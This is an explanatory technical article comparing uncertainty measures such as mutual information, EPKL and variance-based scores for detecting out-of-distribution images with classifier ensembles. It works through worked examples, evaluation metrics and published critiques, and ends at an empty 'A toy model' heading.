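# Comparing Uncertainty Measures for Out-of-Distribution Detection

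## What is being compared when uncertainty measures are ranked?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine learning model's training data. Image classifiers need it because they choose from a fixed list of classes. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, including airplane, bird, dog and truck. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 will assign any picture to one of those ten classes, even a picture of an apple. Software that detects that the apple is unfamiliar can pass the picture to a person or withhold a prediction.

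Some detectors use several predictions for the same input. An ensemble is a finite set of such predictions, and each prediction, or the network behind it, is a member. An uncertainty measure is a formula that turns the members' predictions into one number. Detectors treat a high number as a sign that the input is OOD and a low number as a sign that it is in-distribution (ID), meaning that it comes from the same distribution as the training data. Researchers use several measures and disagree about which detects OOD inputs best.

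### From one image to one score

Suppose an ensemble of three classifiers, trained to recognize cats, dogs and trucks, is given a photograph of an apple. In this invented example, the first member assigns a probability of 0.8 to cat, the second 0.8 to dog, and the third 0.8 to truck. Each assigns 0.1 to each of the other two classes. The mean prediction, which is the average of the three members' predictions, is one third for each class.

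Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. For class probabilities pₖ, it is H(p) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, in bits. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes are equally likely, which for three classes gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The usual measure of total uncertainty is the entropy of the mean prediction, which is 1.58 bits for the apple. Each member's prediction has an entropy of only 0.92 bits. The difference comes from the members' disagreement.

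The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures that gap. The divergence from a distribution p to a distribution q is KL(p‖q) = Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ/qₖ), the average extra surprise of someone who expects q when the outcomes follow p. It is zero only when p and q are the same, and swapping them generally changes its value. For the apple, the divergence is 0.66 bits from any one member to the mean prediction and 0.74 bits from the mean prediction to that member. The entropy of the mean prediction always equals the average entropy of the members plus the average KL divergence from each member to the mean prediction. For the apple, this gives 1.58 = 0.92 + 0.66.

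Researchers usually interpret the average member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the KL term, called mutual information (MI), as epistemic uncertainty. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the randomness of the outcome itself, which more data cannot remove, and epistemic uncertainty as a lack of knowledge about the true probabilities, which more data could reduce.

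| Image | Members' probabilities (cat, dog, truck) | Total | Average member entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photo of a dog | all three: 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Dark photo, either cat or dog | all three: 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Apple, members confident | 0.8 on cat, on dog and on truck respectively | 1.58 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Apple, members unsure | all three: ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |

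The dark photo shows why total uncertainty is split. Its total uncertainty is well above that of the clear dog, although it belongs to a familiar class and the members agree perfectly about it. Because they agree, MI is zero for the dark photo. It is highest for the apple in the third row.

We can expect members to disagree on apples because training pushes them all towards the correct labels on the training images, and so towards each other, but nothing makes them agree on images unlike those. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) call an input from a never-seen distribution the prototypical case of ignorance in *probly*, a paper on a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods. Epistemic uncertainty should therefore be systematically higher on OOD inputs than on ID ones, and OOD detection has become a common test of whether a score captures epistemic uncertainty.

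This expectation fails in the last row of the table. With three classes, total uncertainty can be at most 1.58 bits, so MI must be small when each member is close to undecided. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) explains that an ensemble is diverse only if its members disagree confidently. An unfamiliar image that leaves every member unsure therefore gets high total uncertainty but low MI.

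The names "aleatoric" and "epistemic" can also be misleading. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call the division a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either type depending on the model class and the input features. For example, the apple's 0.92 bits of "aleatoric" uncertainty cannot be noise in the labels, because none of the three labels is right.

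### From scores to a figure for the whole detector

Setting a threshold turns a score into a detector. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which describes a standard benchmark for OOD detection, defines the detector as a function that returns 1 (OOD) when the score S(x) is at least λ and 0 (ID) otherwise. With MI as the score and λ at 0.5 bits, the detector flags the apple in the third row and classifies the other three images as ID. With total uncertainty and λ at 0.9 bits, it flags both versions of the apple but also the dark photo. Raising λ to 1.2 bits would stop it from flagging the dark photo.

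Every choice of the threshold λ trades missed OOD images against false alarms. Accuracy is a poor guide to this choice when OOD images are rare, because a detector that never flags anything is then nearly always right. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) pointed out this problem. Most studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) instead of accuracy, because it covers all thresholds. The curve plots the true-positive rate, which is the share of OOD images that the detector flags, against the false-positive rate, which is the share of ID images that it flags by mistake.

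Suppose three ID images score 0.05, 0.20 and 0.60, and three OOD images score 0.30, 0.50 and 0.66 (the apple). Lowering the threshold step by step gives the following results.

| Threshold λ | OOD images flagged | ID images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.60 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.50 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.30 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.20 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.05 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

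The area under this staircase is 7/9, or about 0.78. Counting pairs is an easier way to get the same figure. There are nine ways to pair an OOD image with an ID image. The apple scores higher than all three ID images, and each of the other two OOD images scores higher than two of them, so seven of the nine pairs are in the right order. AUROC is thus the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input. It ranges from 0.5 for chance performance to 1 when every OOD input scores higher than every ID input.

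AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score or switching from bits to natural logarithms does not change it, so researchers can compare formulas with different units and ranges. Two measures can differ in AUROC only if they order at least one pair of ID and OOD images differently. AUROC does not account for how common OOD inputs are, and *A Baseline* recommends also using the area under the precision-recall curve when the two groups differ greatly in size.

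The false-positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR@95) is measured at a single threshold, and lower is better. In the example, catching at least 95% of the three OOD images means catching all three. This requires a threshold of 0.30, at which one of the three ID images causes a false alarm, so FPR@95 is 33%. This calculation treats OOD images as the positives, as Zhang and colleagues do. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treat ID images as the positives. Under that convention, the detector has to accept at least 95% of the ID images, which here means accepting every score up to 0.60. It then wrongly accepts two of the three OOD images, so the same six scores give an FPR@95 of 67%. AUROC is the same under both conventions, provided the direction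 of the score is reversed when the convention changes. FPR@95 figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same convention.

### Which images count as unfamiliar

Zhang and colleagues formally define a distribution as OOD when nearly all of its probability lies in a region where the reference distribution has almost none. Their example is a car shown to an animal classifier. Benchmarks approximate this definition with whole datasets, so each test uses a dataset pairing of one ID and one OOD dataset. Images that overlap with the ID data have to be removed from the OOD dataset. For their CIFAR-10 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues used an OOD set that excluded 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images because they overlapped with CIFAR.

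An apple shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier is an example of semantic shift, because the class is new. A blurred photograph of a dog is an example of covariate shift, because the class is known but the image looks different. Zhang and colleagues count the blurred dog as ID because the right answer is still "dog", so a detector that flags it is wrong. *DisCoPatch* (2025), which presents a detection method, lists corrupted ID images as one kind of OOD data, so flagging them is correct. A measure that reacts strongly to blur would therefore score worse under the first protocol than under the second.

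Images with new classes are called near OOD if they closely resemble the training data and far OOD if they hardly resemble it. For CIFAR-10, the apple is near OOD because it is a photograph of a single object, like the training images, while a handwritten digit is far OOD. The border is less clear for ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes. Zhang and colleagues judged the meanings of its labels too ambiguous to use as a guide, so they grouped the OOD datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them. They put OpenImage-O, which contains everyday photographs, in the far group. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) gives the same dataset as an example of near OOD. It also describes newer work that treats semantic shift as continuous and splits test data into graded subsets.

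### The formula and the networks behind it

An AUROC figure depends on how the ensemble members were produced, as well as on the formula and the test images. Researchers may train several networks independently (a deep ensemble), run one network repeatedly while dropout switches off random units, or draw weights from a Laplace approximation, a bell-shaped distribution around the weights of a trained network. They may also give one shared network several output heads, which takes less compute. Each of these ensemble constructions can yield different predictions for the same image of an apple.

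Gillis and Trappenberg base their survey on separating how an ensemble is constructed from how its uncertainty is measured. The measure uses only the members' predictions, so any method that supplies explicit members or samples can be combined with any formula that takes them as input. Methods that estimate uncertainty in a single pass are an exception. They have their own scores, such as the density of the training data around an input's internal features, and the ensemble formulas apply only after someone has drawn samples from their predictive distribution.

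A comparison of measures therefore has to keep the members fixed and change only the formula. If a dropout network scored by entropy beat a deep ensemble scored by MI, we couldn't tell whether the formula or the networks made the difference. Many benchmarks instead compare methods for building ensembles. In the OOD test of the *probly* benchmark, for example, Hofman, Damke and colleagues compute an epistemic score for each method and compare the methods. This helps someone choose how to build an ensemble, but it provides little evidence about which formula to apply once the ensemble exists.

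### The rival answers

Even studies that keep the members fixed disagree about which measure is best. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) conclude that MI performs best for OOD detection, though they warn that AUROC depends on the particular kind of shift in the test data as well as on the properties of the measure. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues argued in 2023 for the expected pairwise KL divergence (EPKL), which compares the members with one another instead of with their mean. In a broader comparison a year later, *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024), the same four researchers reported that total uncertainty did better than the epistemic measures. The findings may conflict partly because the studies compared different measures, since the 2025 study compared MI with two other epistemic measures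 and left EPKL out of its OOD comparison. In their July 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg don't choose a best measure. They write that the best measure in practice "depends on the ensemble and the nature of the shift", and that only experiments on standard test suites can establish it.

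## What does each measure compute, and when do two measures disagree?

The uncertainty measures in published comparisons are computed from the same ensemble members but can rank the same inputs differently. Most of them differ in the loss that defines a bad prediction or in the distributions that the formula compares. Three invented inputs show the effects of these differences. Each input is classified by a two-member ensemble into one of two classes.

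| Input | Member 1 | Member 2 | Mean prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| B | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.999999, 0.000001 | 0.85, 0.15 |
| C | 0.65, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.5, 0.5 |

On A, the members predict different classes with high confidence. On B, they predict the same class, but member 1 gives the other class a probability of 0.3 and member 2 gives it almost none. On C, they predict different classes, but only mildly. Entropies and divergences are now in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). In the formulas, M is the number of members, K the number of classes, pₘ the prediction of member m, p̄ the mean prediction, and "avg" an average over the members.

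### One recipe, three losses

A scoring rule assigns a loss ℓ(q, y) to predicted class probabilities q when the true class is y. If the classes occur with probabilities θ, the expected loss of predicting q is L(q, θ) = Σₖ θₖ ℓ(q, k). The rule is proper if predicting θ minimizes the expected loss for every θ, and strictly proper if θ is always the only minimizer.

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, derive a family of measures from this definition. They split the expected loss into L(θ, θ), which remains even for someone who knows θ, and the extra loss D(q, θ) = L(q, θ) − L(θ, θ), which comes from predicting q instead. Nobody knows θ for a real image, so each member takes its place in turn while the ensemble predicts its mean:

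- Total uncertainty is avg L(p̄, pₘ), which equals L(p̄, p̄).
- Aleatoric uncertainty is avg L(pₘ, pₘ).
- Epistemic uncertainty is avg D(p̄, pₘ), the total minus the aleatoric term.

The equality in the first line holds because the expected loss is linear in θ, so averaging it over the members is the same as evaluating it at their mean. The epistemic term is then how much a forecaster could expect to reduce the loss by learning which member was right. Each choice of ℓ produces its own triple.

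| Loss | Penalty ℓ(q, y) | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −ln q(y) | H(p̄) | avg H(pₘ) | avg KL(pₘ‖p̄), which is MI |
| Brier | Σₖ (qₖ − [k = y])² | 1 − Σₖ p̄ₖ² | avg (1 − Σₖ pₘₖ²) | avg Σₖ (pₘₖ − p̄ₖ)², the squared-difference measure |
| Zero-one | 0 if y is the top class of q, otherwise 1 | 1 − max p̄ | avg (1 − max pₘ) | avg (max pₘ) − max p̄, the zero-one measure |

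The bracket [k = y] is 1 when k is the true class and 0 otherwise. For input A, log loss gives 0.693 = 0.325 + 0.368, Brier loss gives 0.50 = 0.18 + 0.32, and zero-one loss gives 0.5 = 0.1 + 0.4.

Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, derive the Brier triple differently, by treating each class as a separate yes-or-no variable. The variance of that variable is the average of pₘₖ(1 − pₘₖ) over the members plus the variance of pₘₖ across them. Summed over the classes, these three quantities give the total, aleatoric and epistemic terms respectively. A user can weight the classes in this sum, for example to give more weight to a disease subtype whose treatment is costly. Because of this derivation, the literature also calls the squared-difference measure "variance-based" or "label-wise variance".

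A disagreement of a given size adds more to MI when the class's mean probability is small, but it adds the same amount to the squared-difference measure whatever the mean. When the members' predictions are close together, MI is roughly ½ Σₖ vₖ/p̄ₖ, where vₖ and p̄ₖ are the variance and mean of the members' probabilities for class k. The squared-difference measure is Σₖ vₖ. On inputs B and C, for example, the members' probabilities are 0.3 apart, and the squared-difference measure is 0.045 for both. MI is 0.12 for B, where the disputed class has a mean probability of 0.15, and 0.05 for C.

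The zero-one measure misses more disagreement. Log loss and Brier loss are strictly proper, but zero-one loss is only proper, because it depends on the top class alone. Predicting that class with probability 0.7 or 0.999999 gives the same loss. The measure is therefore zero for B, although the members assign very different probabilities to the second class. Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that epistemic uncertainty about the true distribution can remain in such cases. A detector using this measure cannot rank inputs on which the members agree about the top class, because they all get the same score.

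### Comparing members with one another

Reverse mutual information (RMI) swaps the arguments of the divergence in MI, so that RMI = avg KL(p̄‖pₘ). EPKL averages the divergence over all ordered pairs of members:

EPKL = (1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ KL(pᵢ‖pⱼ)

Schweighofer and colleagues argued for EPKL in 2023, objecting that MI treats the mean prediction as if it were the true distribution. Any member could be the true model, they reasoned, but the mean may not match any plausible model. The apple from the earlier example illustrates this objection, since none of the three confident members predicts the mean of one third for each class.

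EPKL is exactly the sum of MI and RMI. Writing out the divergence gives

EPKL = (1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ pᵢₖ (ln pᵢₖ − ln pⱼₖ).

The part with ln pᵢₖ does not involve j, so its average is minus the average member entropy. In the part with ln pⱼₖ, member i appears only through pᵢₖ, whose average is p̄ₖ. This leaves

EPKL = −avg H(pₘ) − avg Σₖ p̄ₖ ln pₘₖ.

For any member, −Σₖ p̄ₖ ln pₘₖ = H(p̄) + KL(p̄‖pₘ). Substituting this gives

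EPKL = [H(p̄) − avg H(pₘ)] + avg KL(p̄‖pₘ) = MI + RMI.

EPKL can therefore never be smaller than MI. The identity also reduces the computation needed for EPKL. Gillis and Trappenberg list that computation as growing with M², because it compares every ordered pair of members. Computing MI and RMI separately and adding them takes only 2M divergences between a member and the mean. For ten members, that is 20 divergences instead of 90.

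The identity requires an average over all M² ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself, for which the divergence is zero. In the appendix to their 2024 framework, Schweighofer and colleagues leave out these self-pairs and divide by M(M − 1) instead. This doubles EPKL for two members and raises it by a ninth for ten. The ranking of inputs stays the same for a given ensemble, but EPKL values computed under the two conventions are not directly comparable.

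Under Brier loss, the counterparts of MI, RMI and EPKL rank inputs identically. Squared distance is symmetric, so the counterparts of MI and RMI are equal, and EPKL's pairwise counterpart is exactly twice as large.

The expected pairwise Jensen-Shannon divergence (EPJS) also compares predictions in pairs, but the divergence for each pair is at most ln 2. For two predictions with midpoint c = ½(pᵢ + pⱼ), the Jensen-Shannon divergence is ½KL(pᵢ‖c) + ½KL(pⱼ‖c), which is symmetric. EPJS averages it over all M² pairs. Every pair has its own midpoint, so no identity like the one for EPKL avoids the quadratic number of comparisons. With two members, the midpoint is the mean prediction, and two of the four ordered pairs compare a member with itself and add zero. EPJS is therefore half of MI, and the two measures rank all inputs identically. With three or more members, their rankings can differ.

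### Which model predicts, and which one stands in for the truth?

Schweighofer and colleagues arrange the log-loss measures in a grid. They start from the cross-entropy CE(p, q) = −Σₖ pₖ ln qₖ between the model that makes the prediction and the true model. It is the sum of H(p) and KL(p‖q), which they interpret as aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, respectively. Since the true model is unknown, a user must choose a substitute for it, as well as which model counts as the predictor. Three options for each choice give nine epistemic terms.

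| Predicting model | Truth: one reference model r | Truth: mean prediction | Truth: every member in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen member p₁ | KL(p₁‖r) | KL(p₁‖p̄) | avg KL(p₁‖pₘ) |
| Mean prediction | KL(p̄‖r) | 0 | RMI |
| Every member in turn | avg KL(pₘ‖r) | MI | EPKL |

The reference model in the first column could be a larger network used to check a small one, or the previous version of a product. It need not be a good estimate of the truth.

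The aleatoric term depends only on the row. It is H(p₁) in the first row, H(p̄) in the second and the average member entropy in the third. The total uncertainty is the same in the second and third rows of each column. The entropy of the mean prediction, H(p̄), is therefore the total uncertainty both in the cell for MI and in the cell above it, but in the upper cell it is all aleatoric because the epistemic term is zero. One paper may therefore report that "aleatoric uncertainty" detected OOD inputs best, and another that "total uncertainty" did, when both computed the same quantity.

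The last column has its own total, H(p̄) + RMI, which equals the average member entropy plus EPKL. This total is 1.20 nats for A and 1.28 for B, while the usual total uncertainty is 0.69 for A and 0.42 for B. Both quantities are called "total uncertainty", but they rank these inputs in opposite orders.

The grid also gives MI a different meaning. The scoring-rule account treats the mean as the prediction and each member in turn as the truth, while the grid reverses these roles. Both give avg KL(pₘ‖p̄), so we cannot tell from the formula which interpretation is right.

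### Distances, intervals and gates

Some measures do not come from a scoring rule at all. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, compute six epistemic measures from the same members. Two of them are MI and the squared-difference measure. A third, the Wasserstein measure, is the average amount of probability that has to move before all members agree:

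W = min over q of avg ½‖pₘ − q‖₁

Here q can be any distribution over the classes, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. Wang and colleagues sum over the members instead of averaging, which multiplies every score by M. With two classes, the best q is the median of the members' predictions. With more classes, finding it requires solving an optimisation problem for each input.

The median makes the Wasserstein measure less sensitive to one outlying member than the squared-difference measure is. Suppose ten members classify two images into two classes. On the first image, nine members give the same probability for a class and the tenth gives one that differs by 0.8. On the second, five members give one probability and five give another, 0.3 apart. The squared-difference measure is higher for the first image (0.115 against 0.045), while the Wasserstein measure is higher for the second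 (0.15 against 0.08). Both measures barely change when a predicted probability goes from 0.01 to 0.000001, because they use differences between probabilities rather than ratios.

The other three measures work on a credal set, which is a set of distributions that all count as plausible. Wang and colleagues take the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each class, and include every distribution that stays within these intervals. The entropy difference is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest. Maximum mean imprecision is the largest gap, across all groups of classes, between a group's highest and lowest combined probability in the set. The generalized Hartley measure adds up contributions from all groups of classes, each weighted by the logarithm of the group's size. Ten classes already form 1,024 groups, and each added class doubles that number, so the direct calculation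 becomes impractical for a thousand classes.

With two classes, maximum mean imprecision and the generalized Hartley measure in bits both equal the length of the interval. The entropy difference is less intuitive because it can be larger for a shorter interval. For A, the plausible probabilities of the first class run from 0.1 to 0.9, and the entropy difference is 0.37 nats. For B, they run only from 0.7 to almost 1, but the entropy falls from 0.61 nats to nearly zero over that range, so the entropy difference ranks B above A. All credal measures built this way depend only on the extreme members. Nine members against one produce the same intervals as five against five if the extremes are the same.

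Variance gating starts from the idea that a probability deserves less trust when the members disagree about it. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions*, multiply each member's probability for class y by a gate

Γ(y) = 1 − exp(−μ(y)/(kσ(y) + ε))

and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Here μ(y) and σ(y) are the mean and standard deviation of the members' probabilities for y, k is a sensitivity setting that the user chooses, and ε is a tiny constant such as 10⁻⁸ that prevents division by zero. The usual entropy decomposition then applies to the gated predictions. On input B with k = 1, the gate is almost 1 for the first class and 0.63 for the second, which turns member 1's prediction from (0.7, 0.3) into about (0.79, 0.21) and brings it closer to member 2.

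The same authors also propose a margin score that needs no entropy. For the two classes i and j with the highest mean probabilities, it is

1 − μ(i)·[1 − exp(−(μ(i) − μ(j))/(σ(i) + σ(j) + ε))].

This margin is quick to compute because it needs only the means and standard deviations of two classes. But it reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the top two classes tie, whether or not the members disagree, so the dark photo of a cat or a dog from the earlier table would score 1. The margin also reacts strongly to ordinary ambiguity, although Gillis and Trappenberg later list it among the epistemic measures.

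### Where the rankings diverge

The formulas give the following scores for the three inputs. The last column shows how the computation per input grows once the members' predictions and their mean are available.

| Measure | A | B | C | Range | Work grows with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0 to ln K | K |
| MI | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0 to ln K | MK |
| RMI | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.05 | no upper limit | MK |
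| EPKL | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.09 | no upper limit | MK (through MI + RMI) |
| EPJS | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0 to ln 2 | M²K |
| Squared difference | 0.32 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0 to 1 − 1/K | MK |
| Zero-one | 0.40 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 to 1 − 1/K | MK |
| Wasserstein | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 to 1 − 1/K | one optimisation |
| Credal entropy difference | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0 to ln K | two optimisations |
| Maximum mean imprecision | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 to 1 | number of groups of classes |
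| Variance-gated margin | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0 to 1 | K |

Total uncertainty is the same for A and C because it depends only on the mean prediction, which they share. MI is highest for A, and EPKL is highest for B. The squared-difference measure is equal for B and C, while the zero-one measure ranks C above B and MI ranks B above C. If A were an OOD image and B an ID image, MI would order the pair correctly and EPKL would not. The reverse would hold if B were the OOD image and A the ID image.

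EPKL ranks B first because of one term, the divergence from member 1 to member 2. This term is 3.53 nats, compared with 0.36 nats in the other direction. Member 1 assigns the second class a fairly high probability, while member 2 assigns it a probability of one in a million. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, so it keeps growing as the smaller one approaches zero.

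An EPKL ranking can depend on the floor that software usually imposes on probabilities because the logarithm of zero is undefined. If the floor is 0.001 instead of 0.000001, member 2's prediction for B becomes (0.999, 0.001), and B's EPKL falls from 0.97 to about 0.45. A's EPKL stays at 0.88, since none of its probabilities is near the floor. A now ranks first, although the networks and the images are the same. The order switches at a floor of about 0.0000035. Below that, each tenfold reduction in the floor adds about 0.17 nats to B's EPKL, without limit.

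MI for B hardly changes, from 0.117 to 0.114. For each class, the mean prediction is at least 1/M of any member's probability, so the ratio pₘₖ/p̄ₖ cannot exceed M. This limits MI to at most ln M, in addition to the limit of ln K. RMI has no such bound because it divides by the members' own probabilities. Schweighofer and colleagues note that, in the grid, only the column that uses the mean prediction as the truth guarantees finite values whether the predictor is the mean prediction or a member.

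The same researchers measured how common such disagreements are in real networks. They trained ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-10 and used Kendall's rank correlation to compare how the formulas ranked images. On the CIFAR-10 test images, MI, RMI and EPKL were highly correlated with one another. On LSUN, a dataset of scenes used as OOD data, correlations between measures were very low overall, though those among these three were still some of the strongest. The researchers attribute the high correlation among the three to the identity EPKL = MI + RMI, but the identity alone does not guarantee it, since MI and RMI could still vary independently. Another reason may be that ensemble members agree closely on most familiar images, and MI and RMI are almost equal when disagreement is small, as they are for input C. The choice of formula would then matter least on ID images and most on OOD ones.

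### What critics say about MI and EPKL

The best-known criticism of MI, in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022), starts from axioms that a good measure should satisfy. The axioms are stated for a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over predictions. An ensemble is a finite sample from such a distribution. Some of the axioms are uncontroversial: uncertainty should never be negative, and epistemic uncertainty should vanish when all the probability rests on one prediction. Others concern the maximum uncertainty, the effect of spreading predictions further apart, and the effect of moving them all in the same direction.

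The axiom about the maximum requires epistemic uncertainty to be highest when every prediction is equally plausible, which is the usual way to represent complete ignorance. MI violates this axiom. With two classes and a uniform distribution over all predictions, MI is 0.19 nats and the average entropy of the predictions is 0.50 nats. MI reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats when half of the probability is on "certainly class 1" and half on "certainly class 2", even though all other predictions have been ruled out. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that MI measures conflict between hypotheses more than it measures ignorance.

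Sale and colleagues, including Wimmer, later called this axiom hard to satisfy and "not without controversy". Their squared-difference measure also violates it and scores two conflicting certain predictions higher than the uniform distribution, so the objection is not a reason to prefer that measure to MI.

The two measures do differ on the axiom about moving predictions. Under this axiom, epistemic uncertainty should stay the same when all predictions shift by the same amount, because their spread does not change. Adding 0.35 to both first-class probabilities of input C gives input B, to within one millionth. The squared-difference measure stays at 0.045, while MI rises from 0.05 to 0.12. Wimmer and colleagues argue that if location should matter, uncertainty ought to be greater near the middle, which is the opposite of what MI gives. One possible reply comes from the scoring-rule account.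 Under log loss, an error about a nearly impossible class adds more loss than an equally large error about an even chance, so finding out which member is right would reduce the loss more for B than for C. Whether the rise in MI is a fault depends on whether epistemic uncertainty means spread or avoidable loss.

Sale and colleagues proved that MI cannot fall when predictions move further apart around an unchanged mean, contrary to one of Wimmer and colleagues' original criticisms. MI is the average of KL(p‖p̄), which is convex in p, so by Jensen's inequality, extra spread around the same mean can only raise MI or leave it unchanged. The comparison Wimmer and colleagues used to support their claim also moves the mean, from 0.7 to 0.5, so it does not test the axiom. Inputs C and A do have the same mean, and MI rises from 0.05 for C to 0.37 for A. Total uncertainty stays at 0.69, which violates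 the stricter version of the axiom, under which extra spread must increase the score.

Wimmer and colleagues also question whether total uncertainty should be the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part. Before a model has seen any data, ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If they share a scale, their difference is zero, so the aleatoric part must be zero even when the labels are noisy. The estimates also depend on each other in practice. The researchers trained deep ensembles and Laplace approximations, with ten members each, on growing shares of two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Label noise does not depend on how much of the data a model has seen, but in three of the four cases the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty started high and fell as the training set grew. This is a serious problem for anyone estimating how much uncertainty more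 data could remove. It matters less for OOD detection, where a detector can use one score without adding the parts together.

Gillis and Trappenberg criticise EPKL as asymmetric and unbounded, and warn that one improbable class can dominate the score and narrow the gap between ID and OOD inputs. The asymmetry objection carries little weight because, although KL divergence is asymmetric, EPKL includes both directions for every pair, so exchanging two members leaves it unchanged. The lack of an upper bound is a weakness, as the effect of the probability floor shows. Defenders of EPKL can answer that the lack of a bound also makes it sensitive to disagreement that has less effect on MI. Gillis and Trappenberg accept this trade-off in EPJS, which removes the instability but gives up some of the sensitivity.

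Satisfying the axioms and being numerically stable are properties of a measure's formula, so neither can establish which measure detects OOD inputs better. A bounded measure that satisfies most of the axioms can still detect badly if unfamiliar images tend to resemble input B, where members agree on the class but differ greatly in confidence. An unstable measure can detect well if few familiar images show that pattern.

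## Can theory name a best measure?

If we know how the OOD images differ from the ID images, theory names the best score exactly. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, among all detectors with the same false-positive rate, the one that catches the most OOD inputs flags those whose likelihood ratio

s*(x) = p_ood(x) / p_id(x)

is above a threshold. Here p_id(x) and p_ood(x) are the densities of the input x under the two distributions. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, note that this settles both of the usual metrics. AUROC and FPR@95 depend on a score only through its ROC curve, and at every false-positive rate the likelihood ratio has the highest possible true-positive rate.

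The proof shows that a detector with a limit on false alarms catches the most OOD images by flagging those with the highest ratio of OOD frequency to ID frequency first. Suppose the detector may flag 5% of ID images by mistake. One kind of picture makes up 1% of the ID images and 20% of the OOD images, a second makes up 4% and 40%, and a third 5% and 30%, so their ratios are 20, 10 and 6. Flagging the first two kinds reaches the 5% limit and catches 60% of the OOD images, while flagging the third kind alone also reaches the limit but catches only 30%.

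The ratio contains p_ood, so the best score depends on the shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which each input is a single number, x. ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. The ratio is exp(2x − 2), which rises with x, so the best score is x, with an AUROC of 0.92. If the OOD mean were −2 instead, the same score would have an AUROC of 0.08.

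A detector that knows only the ID density would flag numbers far from zero in either direction. Its AUROC is 0.86 for both shifts, which is lower than the best score for each, but it is a much safer choice when the direction is unknown. Li and colleagues also conclude from the example that a more accurate model of the ID data can be a worse detector. Suppose the detector flags numbers that have low density under a normal distribution with mean μ. Moving μ far below zero makes the distribution a very poor model of the ID data but improves detection of the shift to 2.

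### Scores computed from the members' predictions

Uncertainty measures use only the members' predictions for an image x. Let z be the list of these predictions, and let g_id(z) and g_ood(z) be its distributions on ID and OOD images. By the same lemma, the best score computable from z is g_ood(z)/g_id(z). It can match s*(x) but never beat it, because two images with identical predictions get identical scores, even if one is an OOD dog and the other an ID truck.

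A measure chosen in advance ranks all possible lists of predictions in a fixed order, but their order by g_ood(z)/g_id(z) depends on the shift. In the first section's example, the members are confident but contradict each other on one apple, and are all undecided on the other. MI ranks the contradiction higher. If a few ID images also produce contradictions and a shift produces only indecision, MI orders these ID-OOD pairs wrongly, and a score that ranks indecision higher orders them correctly. If the ID and OOD images swap roles, MI orders them correctly. We can build such a pair of shifts for any two measures that order at least two lists of predictions differently, so no measure is optimal for every shift.

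A measure can still be best for a narrower range of shifts. MI is optimal for a whole family of shifts if, for every shift in the family, g_ood(z)/g_id(z) depends only on MI and increases with it. When different shifts favor different scores, one score can still be best on average. For a fixed ID dataset, the weighted average AUROC over several OOD datasets equals the AUROC against a mixture of them with the same weights. The lemma applies to that mixture too, so a best average score exists once someone specifies the shifts and their weights. The claim that MI is the best measure for OOD detection is incomplete without this information.

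### A toy model

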